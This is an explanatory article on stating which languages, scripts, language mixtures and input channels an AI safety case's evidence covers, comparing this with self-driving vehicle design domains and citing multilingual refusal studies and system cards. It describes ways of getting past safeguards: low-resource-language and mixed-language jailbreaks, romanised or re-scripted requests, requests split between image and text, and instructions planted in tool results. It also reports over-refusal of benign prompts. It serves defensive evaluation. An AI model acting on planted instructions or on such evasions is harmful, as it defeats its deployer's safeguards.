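# Declaring and enforcing language and modality scope in AI safety cases

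## What does it mean to declare the scope of a safety case?

In a safety case, an organisation sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and engineers in road transport, healthcare and high-rise building have since taken it up (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Interest in safety cases for AI has grown since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made them part of their safety frameworks, the policies under which they manage risks from their most capable models. Typically, a developer writes the case before a major decision such as a launch, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator makes the decision.

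Declaring the scope of a safety case means stating which languages, scripts, language mixtures and kinds of input its evidence covers. For AI systems, the evidence consists largely of tests, and testers work in particular languages. Users of the finished product write in many others, mix two languages in one message, or send photographs and voice recordings.

### A claim and its hidden condition

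*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic vocabulary. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers also add context, the conditions under which someone asserts the claim. Goal Structuring Notation is a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. Under version 3 of its standard (Safety-Critical Systems Club, SCSC, 2021), a claim can be true only in a specified context, which sets the limits within which the claim holds.

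Suppose a parcel company adds a customer-service assistant to its website, built on a language model from another firm. Before launch, staff type 1,000 harmful requests in English, such as a request for help in diverting a stranger's parcel, and the assistant refuses 990 of them. The company then writes a short safety case:

- Claim: the assistant refuses harmful requests.
- Evidence: the report of the 1,000 tests.
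- Argument: the test requests resemble what hostile customers will ask, so the refusal rate in testing predicts the refusal rate in use.
- Context: the company's public website.

The underlying model can converse in dozens of languages, so the assistant answers customers who write in Tagalog or Swahili, even though nobody at the company decided to offer those languages. Customers can also upload a picture of a damaged parcel on the website, and a picture can contain writing.

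The served languages are those in which the deployed product will respond, whether or not they were tested. Here there are dozens. The declared scope is the set of languages, scripts, mixtures and input channels that the company states its evidence covers. An input channel is a route by which content reaches the model, such as typed text, speech or an uploaded file. Here the company has declared no scope. An accurate claim would be "the assistant refuses harmful requests typed in English". Without "typed in English", the claim appears to apply to the assistant in general, and a reviewer cannot see that the test sample stopped resembling real use as soon as a customer wrote in Swahili.

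Under the notation standard, context applies to the whole argument beneath a claim, and nothing in that argument may contradict it. A claim made in the context of a public website therefore needs evidence that covers the whole website, and an English test report does not provide it. When evidence fails to cover a claim, SCSC advises looking for more. If the search fails, the author must weaken the claim or bound it more carefully, then revisit every higher claim that depended on it. If the parcel company limits its lowest claim to typed English, it can no longer claim at the top that the assistant is safe to release on the website, because the website lets anyone write anything.

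Published guidance on AI safety cases already allows for such a statement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats scope as one of four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. Under its guidance, a developer would specify the system and its intended deployment, list the changes that would require an updated case, and record any further restrictions, such as an expiry date or excluded uses. The paper's example of a scope statement gives the model's size, its training and the fact that anyone with a free online account can use it, but doesn't mention language. The example is only illustrative, and it supports an argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, for which language may matter less than it does for an argument about refusals. Still, language is easy to leave out, and anyone with a free account could use the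 model in any language it can process.

### Why results may not carry over

In older industries, an engineer can often justify a claim about untested conditions because the design gives a reason to expect the same result. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Testing, such as checking the effect of bird strikes, is only one step among many. They criticise AI developers for arguing mainly from the absence of problems in tests near release. Lee and colleagues explain that it is hard for developers to offer more than this because nobody writes a large model line by line to a specification. Developers discover what the model can do after training, and its behaviour varies with the wording of the prompt. A developer who has no design reason to expect a model to refuse the same requests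 in Swahili as in English has to test its refusals in Swahili.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, made such measurements for ten languages. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts, most of them harmful, with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They gave every version to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration, for a total of 1.9 million responses. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts in 93% and 97% of cases.

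A failure rate for each language would have mixed several causes together. A model may fail in Swahili because it is weak in every language, because the prompt defeats most models, because Swahili is hard for models in general, or because something goes wrong with that one prompt in Swahili. To pull these apart the researchers adapted item response theory, which examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Their equation for the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is:

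P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first inner bracket holds the model's robustness and the second holds the difficulty it faces, so a safe response becomes more likely than not when robustness exceeds difficulty. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general robustness, and δ, its own adjustment for the language;
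- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English;
- γ, the difficulty of the language across all prompts;
- τ, the gap that remains for this prompt in this language after the other terms have done their work;
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

The researchers fixed δ, γ and τ at zero for English, so each estimate for another language is relative to English. They kept the scale consistent by using the 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages.

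Earlier studies had led people to expect the most failures in low-resource languages, those with little digital text for training and testing. This held for some models, such as GPT models, which often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all those of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The researchers audited Grok's responses in four languages and found signs that it had not understood the prompt in only 2.2% of them, too few to explain the difference. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, though the mix of models changed. So a company cannot assume that its English result is either the best or the worst case.

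The prompt-specific gap τ matters more for a safety claim, because an average can hide it. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder than in English even after accounting for the language's general difficulty, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps clustered in concrete harms such as theft and weapons. A model could therefore have the same overall failure rate in Javanese as in English and still answer a question about weapons in Javanese that it would have refused in English. Low-resource languages also had more borderline prompts, which a model refused on some attempts and answered on others, so a single test run in those languages is unreliable.

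Some of the gaps come from translation errors in the test. The largest gaps in the collection are on a question about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali version mistranslated as warming one up. Native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme gaps. Across the collection, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. A company that buys a translated test set should still pay a speaker of each language to read it.

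One result gives some support for using safety evidence from one language in a safety case for another. When Zhang and colleagues withheld a language from their statistical model, it could still predict which responses in that language would be safe, scoring 0.875 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. General robustness and prompt difficulty evidently carry over between languages. But the score measures how well the model ranks responses from riskier to safer, and a safety case usually needs a failure rate. The gap term also added nothing to the prediction, because a language's particular gaps can't be estimated without data from that language.

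The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader raised the failure rate of one GPT-4o-mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. Every model was closed, most were small, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The prompts were first written in English, which may affect how they work in other languages, and the researchers have not identified the mechanism behind the English result. They tested only typed text in one language at a time, so the study gives no estimate for mixed-language messages, images or speech.

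Behaviours other than refusal can also shift with language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, studies the values that three Claude models express in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective questions, split equally among the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, and had a Claude model mark which of 339 values appeared in each. They reduced the marks to four scales, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. It also leaned most towards caution in English, though caution varied less between languages than warmth did. Anthropic does not yet know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. The Decoder pointed out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation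 left after the controls, and that the model marking the values came from the same family as the models under study. Even so, if the parcel company wanted to claim that its assistant warns customers about risks, a test in English might show the assistant at its most cautious.

### Stating, enforcing and extending a scope

The parcel company's evidence does not cover every language it serves. It can respond in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they are all called "limiting the scope".

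The company can state in its safety case that the claim covers only harmful requests typed in English, so that reviewers can see the limit. Makers of automated vehicles do something similar when they specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. Stating the scope takes little effort and makes the safety case more accurate, but the assistant still answers in Tagalog as it did before. The statement won't protect anyone if the company's board reads "safe within scope" as "safe to launch".

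The company can also enforce the scope, which changes the product. Buhl and colleagues note in a footnote that a safety case may need to address how the developer will prevent uses outside the scope. For languages, the usual proposal is a gate, which checks whether an input is within the declared scope before normal processing begins. A gate for text needs language identification, software that predicts which language a passage is in. If the gate classifies an input as outside the scope, the system uses a fallback, which might be a polite refusal, a translation step or a transfer to a human agent. Many products also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The classifier, too, has been tested in some languages and not others, so adding one does not by itself provide evidence of safety in Tagalog. Once the assistant's safety depends on the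 gate recognising Tagalog, the company's claim about English depends partly on the gate's error rate, and the safety case needs evidence for that too.

The company can also extend the declared scope by gathering new evidence. It tests the assistant in Swahili, with prompts that Swahili speakers have written or checked, and adds the language if the results are good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to want this because a wider scope lets them sell to more people, and they argue that society also gains when more people can use a system for beneficial purposes. This is the slowest option. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that each new language needs its own tests, repeated several times per prompt, with enough prompts about concrete harms to reveal gaps that an overall refusal rate would hide.

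## How far does the comparison with self-driving vehicles hold?

Unlike the parcel company, makers of automated vehicles write down the conditions they built a system for, test against that description, and design the vehicle to stop driving itself when those conditions no longer hold. Much of this method depends on properties of roads, weather and sensors, and languages share only some of those properties.

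### The operational design domain on the road

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an engineering society, prepared with ISO, the international standards body. The taxonomy divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, software handles steering, speed or both while a human driver supervises. At levels 3 and 4, it performs the whole driving task, but only in certain conditions. At level 5, it can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

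An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, which may include road types, weather, lighting, speed, geographical limits and lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Every condition must hold at once, so the vehicle is outside its ODD on the base at night. Manufacturers set these limits, sometimes for business reasons, so the edge of an ODD is not necessarily where the technology would fail.

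A level 3 or 4 system monitors its ODD and prevents its own use outside it. It can check some conditions with a clock or its position on a map, but for others it has to interpret data from its cameras and other sensors. Conditions can also change quickly, and SAE allows brief lapses. In one example, a highway system needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues, using a digital map or the vehicle ahead as a guide. If they fade for longer, it prompts a person to take over.

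That handover is a fallback. A level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or return to its depot.

Engineers also use the ODD to decide what to test. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, explain that a clear boundary replaces an endless range of road conditions with a defined set that testers can work through. They start from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which arranges driving conditions in a hierarchy, and write the conditions in Pkl, Apple's configuration language. Each condition becomes a field with permitted values. In their example, lane width must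 lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The direction of travel must be right-hand or left-hand, and the field has no default, so whoever writes the ODD has to choose. Software can then reject invalid entries.

Their definition is restrictive, so the operational design domain (ODD) includes only what the author lists. A permissive definition includes everything except the listed exclusions. A language field could have a fixed list of permitted values, like the field for direction of travel.

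Regulators now connect the ODD to the safety case. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation centres on a safety-case approach. According to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a single draft guidance document for the regulation covers ODDs, safety cases and monitoring after launch.

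### An ODD for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that most auditors examined a model's general properties without asking where it would be used, and that a model with unlimited uses has too many risks to assess. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by approving particular aircraft designs against specific requirements instead of certifying vehicles in general.

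Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories:

- Application/Domain, such as health, finance or law;
- Users/Agents, including end users, data labellers and the people whose data a model uses;
- Vector, the part of the system or its surroundings through which harm could arise, such as training data, source code or an interface;
- Protected Characteristics, such as age, race and disability;
- Assets, such as computing power, data and money.

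An assessor works through the combinations and records each hazard in a table with a field for every category. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups. The entry lists "Human Health" for the application, "End user" for the person, "Data - Training" for the vector and "Race" for the protected characteristic. The potential effect is a missed cancer.

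The table lists language only under Protected Characteristics, alongside religion and migration status, and lists input data under Vector. If the parcel company used this table, the language field would prompt it to ask whether Swahili speakers receive worse or less safe service. That question is important, but it treats language as a property of a person, whereas a declared scope treats it as a property of the message. An English speaker can paste in a Swahili translation of a request that the assistant refuses in English, and the customer's protected characteristics would not reveal this.

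The omission is easy to fix because Khlaaf presents the categories as a baseline and encourages organisations to add their own. The parcel company could add a category for language, script and input channel. It would still have to find out how likely each hazard is, which Khlaaf leaves to further research.

### The written boundary and the learned one

A written ODD is most informative about safety when the system's performance changes at the limits it describes. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that this happens in systems that learn from data. Engineers can build a mechanical part for a range of temperatures, and a thermometer shows when the air leaves that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings in roughly the way the designers did. A learned model, by contrast, processes arrays of numbers, and its performance may change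 with differences in the input that no person would think to specify. Ryan and McDermid show an image classifier that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also warn that conditions that make driving harder for people, such as fog and rain, may not be the ones that degrade the model's performance.

They fear that engineers who rely on the human description will test the wrong things and become overconfident. More training data may "plug a few more holes" without making the two boundaries match. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicles, accepts part of the premise, noting in its advice on writing ODDs that automated perception differs significantly from human capabilities.

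The measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this objection well. Many configurations failed most often in English, where most people would expect a language model to be safest. The gaps for particular prompts also suggest that a model can be safe on some prompts in a language and unsafe on others, which a scope that lists whole languages would not show.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers examine the trained model to find its actual domain, then decide for each gap whether to change the surrounding system or retrain. Engineers would also monitor for departures from the actual domain during use. Retraining can move the domain's boundary, so they would have to repeat some of the work after each update. Ryan and McDermid admit they don't know how feasible this is.

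A crude version is already feasible for languages. Testers can run the same prompts in many languages and map the failures, though they will not find gaps on prompts that nobody tried. The objection therefore limits what a declared scope can prove, but a reviewer still needs to know which languages the evidence comes from, and that is the main reason to declare a scope.

### Can languages be divided into bins?

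The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data for a machine-learning component to cover its whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned this into a calculation. Their example is software that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft by changing altitude. They described each encounter with five variables and divided each variable into bins:

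- 100 bins for the difference in altitude;
- 32 for the pilot's own rate of climb or descent;
- 32 for the other aircraft's rate;
- 60 for the seconds until the aircraft are closest;
- 9 for the software's previous advice.

Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then collapsed the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical rate into one bin each, because neither was needed to describe the encounters they studied. This left 192,000 combinations.

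Physics removed many more. In these scenarios the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute. If τ is the time in minutes until the aircraft are closest, the largest altitude difference that can still end in a near-collision is:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ) feet

Here the ODD limit is 1,500 feet and the near-collision threshold is 100 feet. With ten seconds left, for example, aircraft more than about 633 feet apart cannot come that close. The researchers excluded such cases and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

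Coverage is the fraction of remaining combinations that contain at least one test, and it must equal 1. The 1.97 million rows of data from the researchers' earlier simulations covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. This low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of combinations still to test is more useful than the percentage.

Stefani and colleagues limit their method to variables that are continuous or that engineers can place in a meaningful order. Time of day qualifies because engineers can convert it into brightness. The method excludes purely categorical variables, and language is one of them. An altitude bin in their example is 30 feet wide, and an engineer can learn something about one end from a test at the other. Swahili and Javanese are not on a comparable scale, so a test in one does not support the same kind of inference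 about the other. Zhang and colleagues found that failures do not reliably increase as the amount of digital text in a language falls, which weakens the case for using that amount, the most obvious candidate, as the scale.

The parcel company can still count categories. Stefani and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, checked for test examples in each pairing of mission pattern and operating environment. If the company wants to cover 12 languages, two input channels and eight kinds of harm, there are 192 combinations. Including messages that mix any two of the languages adds 66 language pairs and raises the total to 1,248.

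The laws of motion can't rule out any combinations of language and modality. Stefani and colleagues let an engineer drop improbable combinations if the certifying authority agrees, but a hostile customer can choose one on purpose.

One test per combination would also be too few. Stefani and colleagues point out that a covered bin shows only that someone tested there, not that the system behaved well. The company would need to use several prompts for each combination, repeat each prompt because a model's answers vary, and set a passing score separately.

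### Where conversations differ from roads

A user can choose a language because the assistant is weak in it, whereas the weather a self-driving car meets is not chosen to make it crash. A driverless taxi can handle a passenger's choice of destination by declining trips outside its area. Malice is harder to handle, but safety engineers have ways to include it. Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard, which a safety assessment can cover. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, advise developers to anticipate hazards by imagining how malicious people would behave in a similar setting. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users taught to post racist messages within a day of its release.

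So the parcel company can keep its scope and add tests that deliberately try to evade it. But it cannot set its priorities by how much traffic each language gets, because an attacker can write every message in Swahili even if only one customer in a thousand uses the language.

A message can also mix several languages. SAE's treatment of faded lane lines offers a partial answer, because it lets a system tolerate a short departure from its ODD. Ryan and McDermid also ask whether a brief drop outside the domain may be acceptable. The highway system can tolerate the gap because it has other sources of information about where the lane runs, but in a message the brief part may be the dangerous one. A customer could write three polite sentences in English and put the harmful request in a six-word Tagalog phrase. The company therefore has to test mixtures and list the ones it covers, or treat every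 mixture as outside the scope.

The check on the boundary can make mistakes, and any check that relies on language identification will. Vehicle engineers have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a narrower operational design domain makes a system easier to assure, but the system must then recognise whether it is inside that domain, and engineers must assure that recognition too.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small pieces, called micro-ODDs, each with its own simple backup guard. The guard might use radar and emergency braking in traffic, or use cameras that look further ahead and slow the vehicle on a highway. A detector selects the right guard, and they think this task may be simple enough to do without AI.

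Some language boundaries are that simple. Computers store Arabic and Latin letters under different codes, so a fixed rule can tell them apart. English and Tagalog share the Latin alphabet, so a rule about letters cannot separate them. The comparison holds in this case, but the parcel company's boundary is harder to detect than a geographical one.

A model's competence also fades gradually, and the model still produces fluent answers in languages that nobody tested. The boundaries of real vehicle ODDs are often vague as well. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum examined the published ODDs of ten commercial driving systems. General Motors excluded "rain" for its Super Cruise system, while comma.ai excluded "heavy rain". Tesla used both expressions for different features. Several systems excluded "sharp" curves, a term that drivers of different skill levels would interpret differently.

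The researchers then took 500 images from each of two comma.ai driving datasets and checked whether they fell within the ODD of openpilot, the company's driving software. On half the images in each sample, three versions of openpilot disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45 degrees, which the researchers counted as a failure. On the other half, the versions agreed to within one degree. The researchers had to meet and agree on rules before they could label the images consistently. Even then, a picture of a hiking trail complied with the written ODD, although the developers clearly never meant to include hiking trails.

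The share judged to be outside the operational design domain (ODD) was 46.4% in one sample and 42.4% in the other. These figures probably overstate the shares in the full datasets, because failures were far rarer there than in the samples. More troubling for a safety case, 30.8% and 26.4% of the failures were inside the ODD.

Vague boundaries are no reason to reject the comparison, although vehicle engineers can make theirs precise by replacing "sharp curve" with a measured curvature. A company can measure failure rates in each language, but no physical quantity marks where competence in Swahili ends.

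Whether a model keeps answering outside its tested scope is a design choice. SAE expects driving systems at levels 3 and 4 to enforce their own limits, whereas a driver supervises at levels 1 and 2. An assistant that doesn't block out-of-scope inputs leaves its users to enforce the limit, much as a level 2 system leaves it to the driver. But customers can't be expected to know which languages the company tested, and hostile users have no reason to stay within them.

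A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing is reasonably safe, but a customer whose message the assistant refuses may still have an urgent problem, so refusal is not clearly a safe state. The vehicle's safe state, called the minimal risk condition, is also less clear than it looks. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses whether a vehicle that stops in a lane of moving traffic has reached one, and proposes two definitions. The attainable condition is the best the driving system can manage given its own limitations. The expected condition is the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of those limitations.

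If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both the best the driving system can do and a minimal risk condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but the system has still failed, because the vehicle could have reached the shoulder. Without this distinction, a manufacturer could call any stop a minimal risk condition, and a system with poor abilities would always meet the standard.

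The same distinction helps with refusals. Suppose a customer writes in Swahili that a parcel of medicine has gone to the wrong address, and the assistant replies in English that it cannot help. This avoids giving an untested answer and may be all the assistant can do. But if a person at the company could have helped, the refusal is like a car stopping in the traffic lane when it could have pulled over. A refusal is also less final than parking a car, since a hostile user can immediately rephrase the request and try again.

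### What carries over

The parcel company can adopt the vehicle makers' practice of writing down a domain and tying the tests to it, and it should use a restrictive list, which excludes anything not named. Hildebrandt and colleagues found that published vehicle ODDs often list what they exclude. For a language model, that approach would admit every dialect and mixture the author forgot to exclude.

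Counting combinations helps find gaps in the tests. The company cannot treat one tested point as evidence about its neighbours or leave out cases because they are rare, although both shortcuts work for aircraft.

The comparison with self-driving vehicles applies most directly to enforcement. No human is ready to take over when a customer switches to Tagalog, so the product itself has to check whether the conversation is within scope. The company should also decide what customers outside the scope should get before its engineers settle for whatever the assistant can already do.

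None of this makes the assistant safe within its declared scope. If further tests show that it gives dangerous answers to one kind of request in English, the company has to fix the assistant or narrow its claim, even though English is one of the declared languages.

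## How should a safety claim specify its languages and input channels?

Each name on a restrictive list needs a fixed meaning. Suppose the parcel company declares "English and Hindi". Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters on their phones, and reviewers might disagree about whether the list covers these messages or a photo of a handwritten Hindi note. To settle such cases, the company has to specify the dialect, script, spelling, language mixing, encoding and channel as well as the language. It also has to report its test results in enough detail to support each entry.

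### Names for languages and scripts

Published standards supply most of the names:

- ISO 639-3 gives each of more than 7,000 languages a three-letter code, such as eng for English and tgl for Tagalog.
- ISO 15924 gives each script a four-letter code, such as Latn for Latin and Deva for Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.
- BCP 47, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, joins a language code to an optional script and country. It uses a two-letter language code where one exists, so hi-Deva is Hindi in Devanagari, hi-Latn is Hindi in Latin letters and pt-BR is Portuguese as used in Brazil.

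A valid language code can still be too broad. ISO 639-3 has one code for Arabic as a whole, ara, and others for its varieties, including Standard Arabic (arb) and Egyptian Arabic (arz). The tag ar-EG, for Arabic in Egypt, could mean either variety, because Egyptians use both. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) lists results by three-letter code beside the number of test items, such as 1,215 for Standard Arabic. The paper measures linguistic ability, not safety, but the same format would suit a safety case.

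*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., 2026) describes a family of small models that the AI company Cohere trained on 70 languages. Its language list includes the supported script wherever it is not Latin. A deployer can see that the list covers Serbian in Cyrillic but would have to ask about Serbian in Latin letters, which is also common. The list gives Javanese script for Javanese, although most people now write it in Latin letters, so anyone reading the list literally would exclude the usual way of writing the language. The researchers also admit that much of their data and software cannot properly separate regional varieties, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese. A developer in that position should declare the variety as unknown.

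Many developers publish less than this. Salamanca and colleagues note that Google advertises more than 140 languages for its Gemma 3 models without naming them, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular language is included. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 119 languages and dialects, but its evaluation suite covered only 65. Meta's Llama 4 has a closed list of supported languages, and California requires developers of frontier models to disclose which languages they support. But a language may be listed as supported even if no one has tested refusals in it.

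### Spelling, encoding and mixtures

The tag hi-Latn identifies the script but not the spelling. Hindi has no single everyday spelling in Latin letters, so people may type the word for "why" as "kyon", "kyun" or "kyu". A company that converts its test prompts to Latin script with one program will test only that program's spellings. It should either collect messages that people typed themselves or limit its claim to those spellings.

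Romanised text can also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The brief describes how an attacker can rewrite a request in another script or in romanised form, so that a filter misses the pattern but the model can still read it.

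Character encoding causes similar trouble. Unicode, the usual standard for text, assigns a number to each character. For years many people in Myanmar typed Burmese with a font called Zawgyi, which assigns some of the numbers differently. The same sentence can therefore reach a model as two different sequences, and a test in standard Unicode does not cover the Zawgyi version. Characters can also look identical but have different numbers, as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" do. Normalisation software can convert many variant characters to a standard form before the model receives them, but the usual methods do not change the Cyrillic letter. The scope should name the normalisation step, and the company should test with it in place.

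BCP 47 has no tag for a particular mixture of languages. Björn Gambäck and Amitava Das devised a common measure of how mixed a message is, the code-mixing index (CMI):

CMI = 100 × [1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u)]

Here n is the number of words in the message and u is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and numerals. The term max(wᵢ) is the number of words in the most frequent language. The index is 0 if no word belongs to a particular language, and it can reach 50 with two languages.

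A 40-word message to the parcel company with 30 English words, 6 Tagalog words and 4 names or numbers has an index of 100 × (1 − 30/36), or about 16.7. The index would be the same if the message had 30 Tagalog words and 6 English ones, or if the harmful request were in the longer part instead of the shorter one. The index can show that the test messages are about as mixed as real ones, but a safety claim also needs to identify the dominant language and the language of the harmful part. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found varied estimates and recommends reporting the language of each component beside the language of the whole prompt, with separate comparisons for each model and language.

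### Channels

For typed text, the language, script and spelling cover most of what a claim needs to specify, but other channels need different details. Writing in an image may be printed or handwritten, and the harmful content may contain no words. Speech has no script, but accent, dialect and background noise can change what the system recognizes. An uploaded file may contain selectable text, scanned pages or both. A tool result is text that the assistant fetches while it works, often written by someone other than the user.

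The parcel company could easily overlook tool results. Its assistant looks up delivery records, which include notes that senders type in any language. A hostile sender could write instructions to the assistant in a note. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this kind of attack, in which English-centred screening misses non-English instructions in documents, web pages or tool outputs. If the company declares only "typed English", a reviewer should ask whether delivery notes count as typed text.

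An attacker can also split a request between channels, for instance by putting the reasoning in text and a trigger in an image. A company that has tested text and images only separately has no evidence about the two together, so the scope should list combinations of channels, just as it lists mixtures of languages. The Forum suggests testing with images that give context in the target language, such as a page of laboratory notes or a diagram of a computer network.

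A model can also wrongly refuse harmless requests in just one channel. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed the model refusing too many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, traced the problem to prompts containing images, and reduced it in later training. The cause would have been harder to find without separate results for images.

### What the Fable 5.1 system card reports

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains one of the more precise public statements about languages in safety testing. Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It measured the harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts where the model's answer did not facilitate the harm.

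Anthropic reported a single rate across all seven languages for each of two configurations. Through the API, which other companies use to build products, the rate was 94.67% with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, it was 99.53% with a near-final system prompt. Both tests left out additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring.

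The failure rate was 5.33% in one configuration and 0.47% in the other, about eleven times lower. So if the parcel company builds on the API and writes its own instructions, it can't cite the claude.ai figure in its safety case, even for English. The scope of a claim has to identify the configuration, including the system prompt.

Anthropic describes the model in general much less precisely than it describes the test. It calls Claude "multilingual" and says that Claude typically responds in the language of the user's input and that output quality varies by language. Its one exact statement about modality is that Claude outputs only text. A deployer who wants to offer Swahili can infer from this description that the model may well answer in Swahili, but the refusal test's seven languages do not include it.

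The combined rate could also hide a weak language among the seven. If each language contributes an equal share of the prompts, the lowest rate that any one of them could have is:

lowest possible rate = 100 − k × (100 − mean)

where k is the number of languages. For the API result this gives 100 − 7 × 5.33, or about 62.7%. A model that gave harmless answers to 62.7% of prompts in Hindi and 100% in the other six languages would have the same average as Fable 5.1. On claude.ai the lowest possible rate is 96.7%, so a high average does limit how bad one language can be. It limits narrower categories much less. Seven languages and 16 policy areas make 112 pairs, and with equal shares the claude.ai figure is compatible with a failure rate of about 53% in one pair and none in the others.

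The assumption of equal shares is reasonable, because in two earlier cards the combined rate matches the simple mean of the seven language rates. Those cards also make a 62.7% result in one language look very unlikely. The rates Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 ranged only from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes most of the decline from its previous model to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. It also grades conservatively, counting against the model some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The weakness is therefore probably in a topic rather than a language. A table of the seven language rates would have shown this, but readers of the card have to infer it from older models.

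Averages have hidden large failures. Mythos Preview had an overall harmless rate of 97.84%, but it failed to respond appropriately in more than 25% of conversations about illegal and controlled substances. Readers know this because Anthropic reported that category separately.

A safety claim needs to report results on benign requests for each language, because results on harmful requests don't show how often a model refuses needlessly. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's harmless response rate on harmful requests was lowest in English, at 99.11%, and highest in Arabic, at 99.87%. But the model also refused 1.09% of benign Arabic prompts, about three times the 0.37% it refused in English.

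Tests in the same system card can differ in scope. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic generated 140,000 harder prompts, half of them harmful, and ran them only in English. Its statement that performance remained strong when users concealed their intent therefore applies to fewer languages than its result for plain requests. A safety case should state the scope of each piece of evidence, because a single scope for the whole document would overstate what the harder test covered.

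### Reporting the worst language

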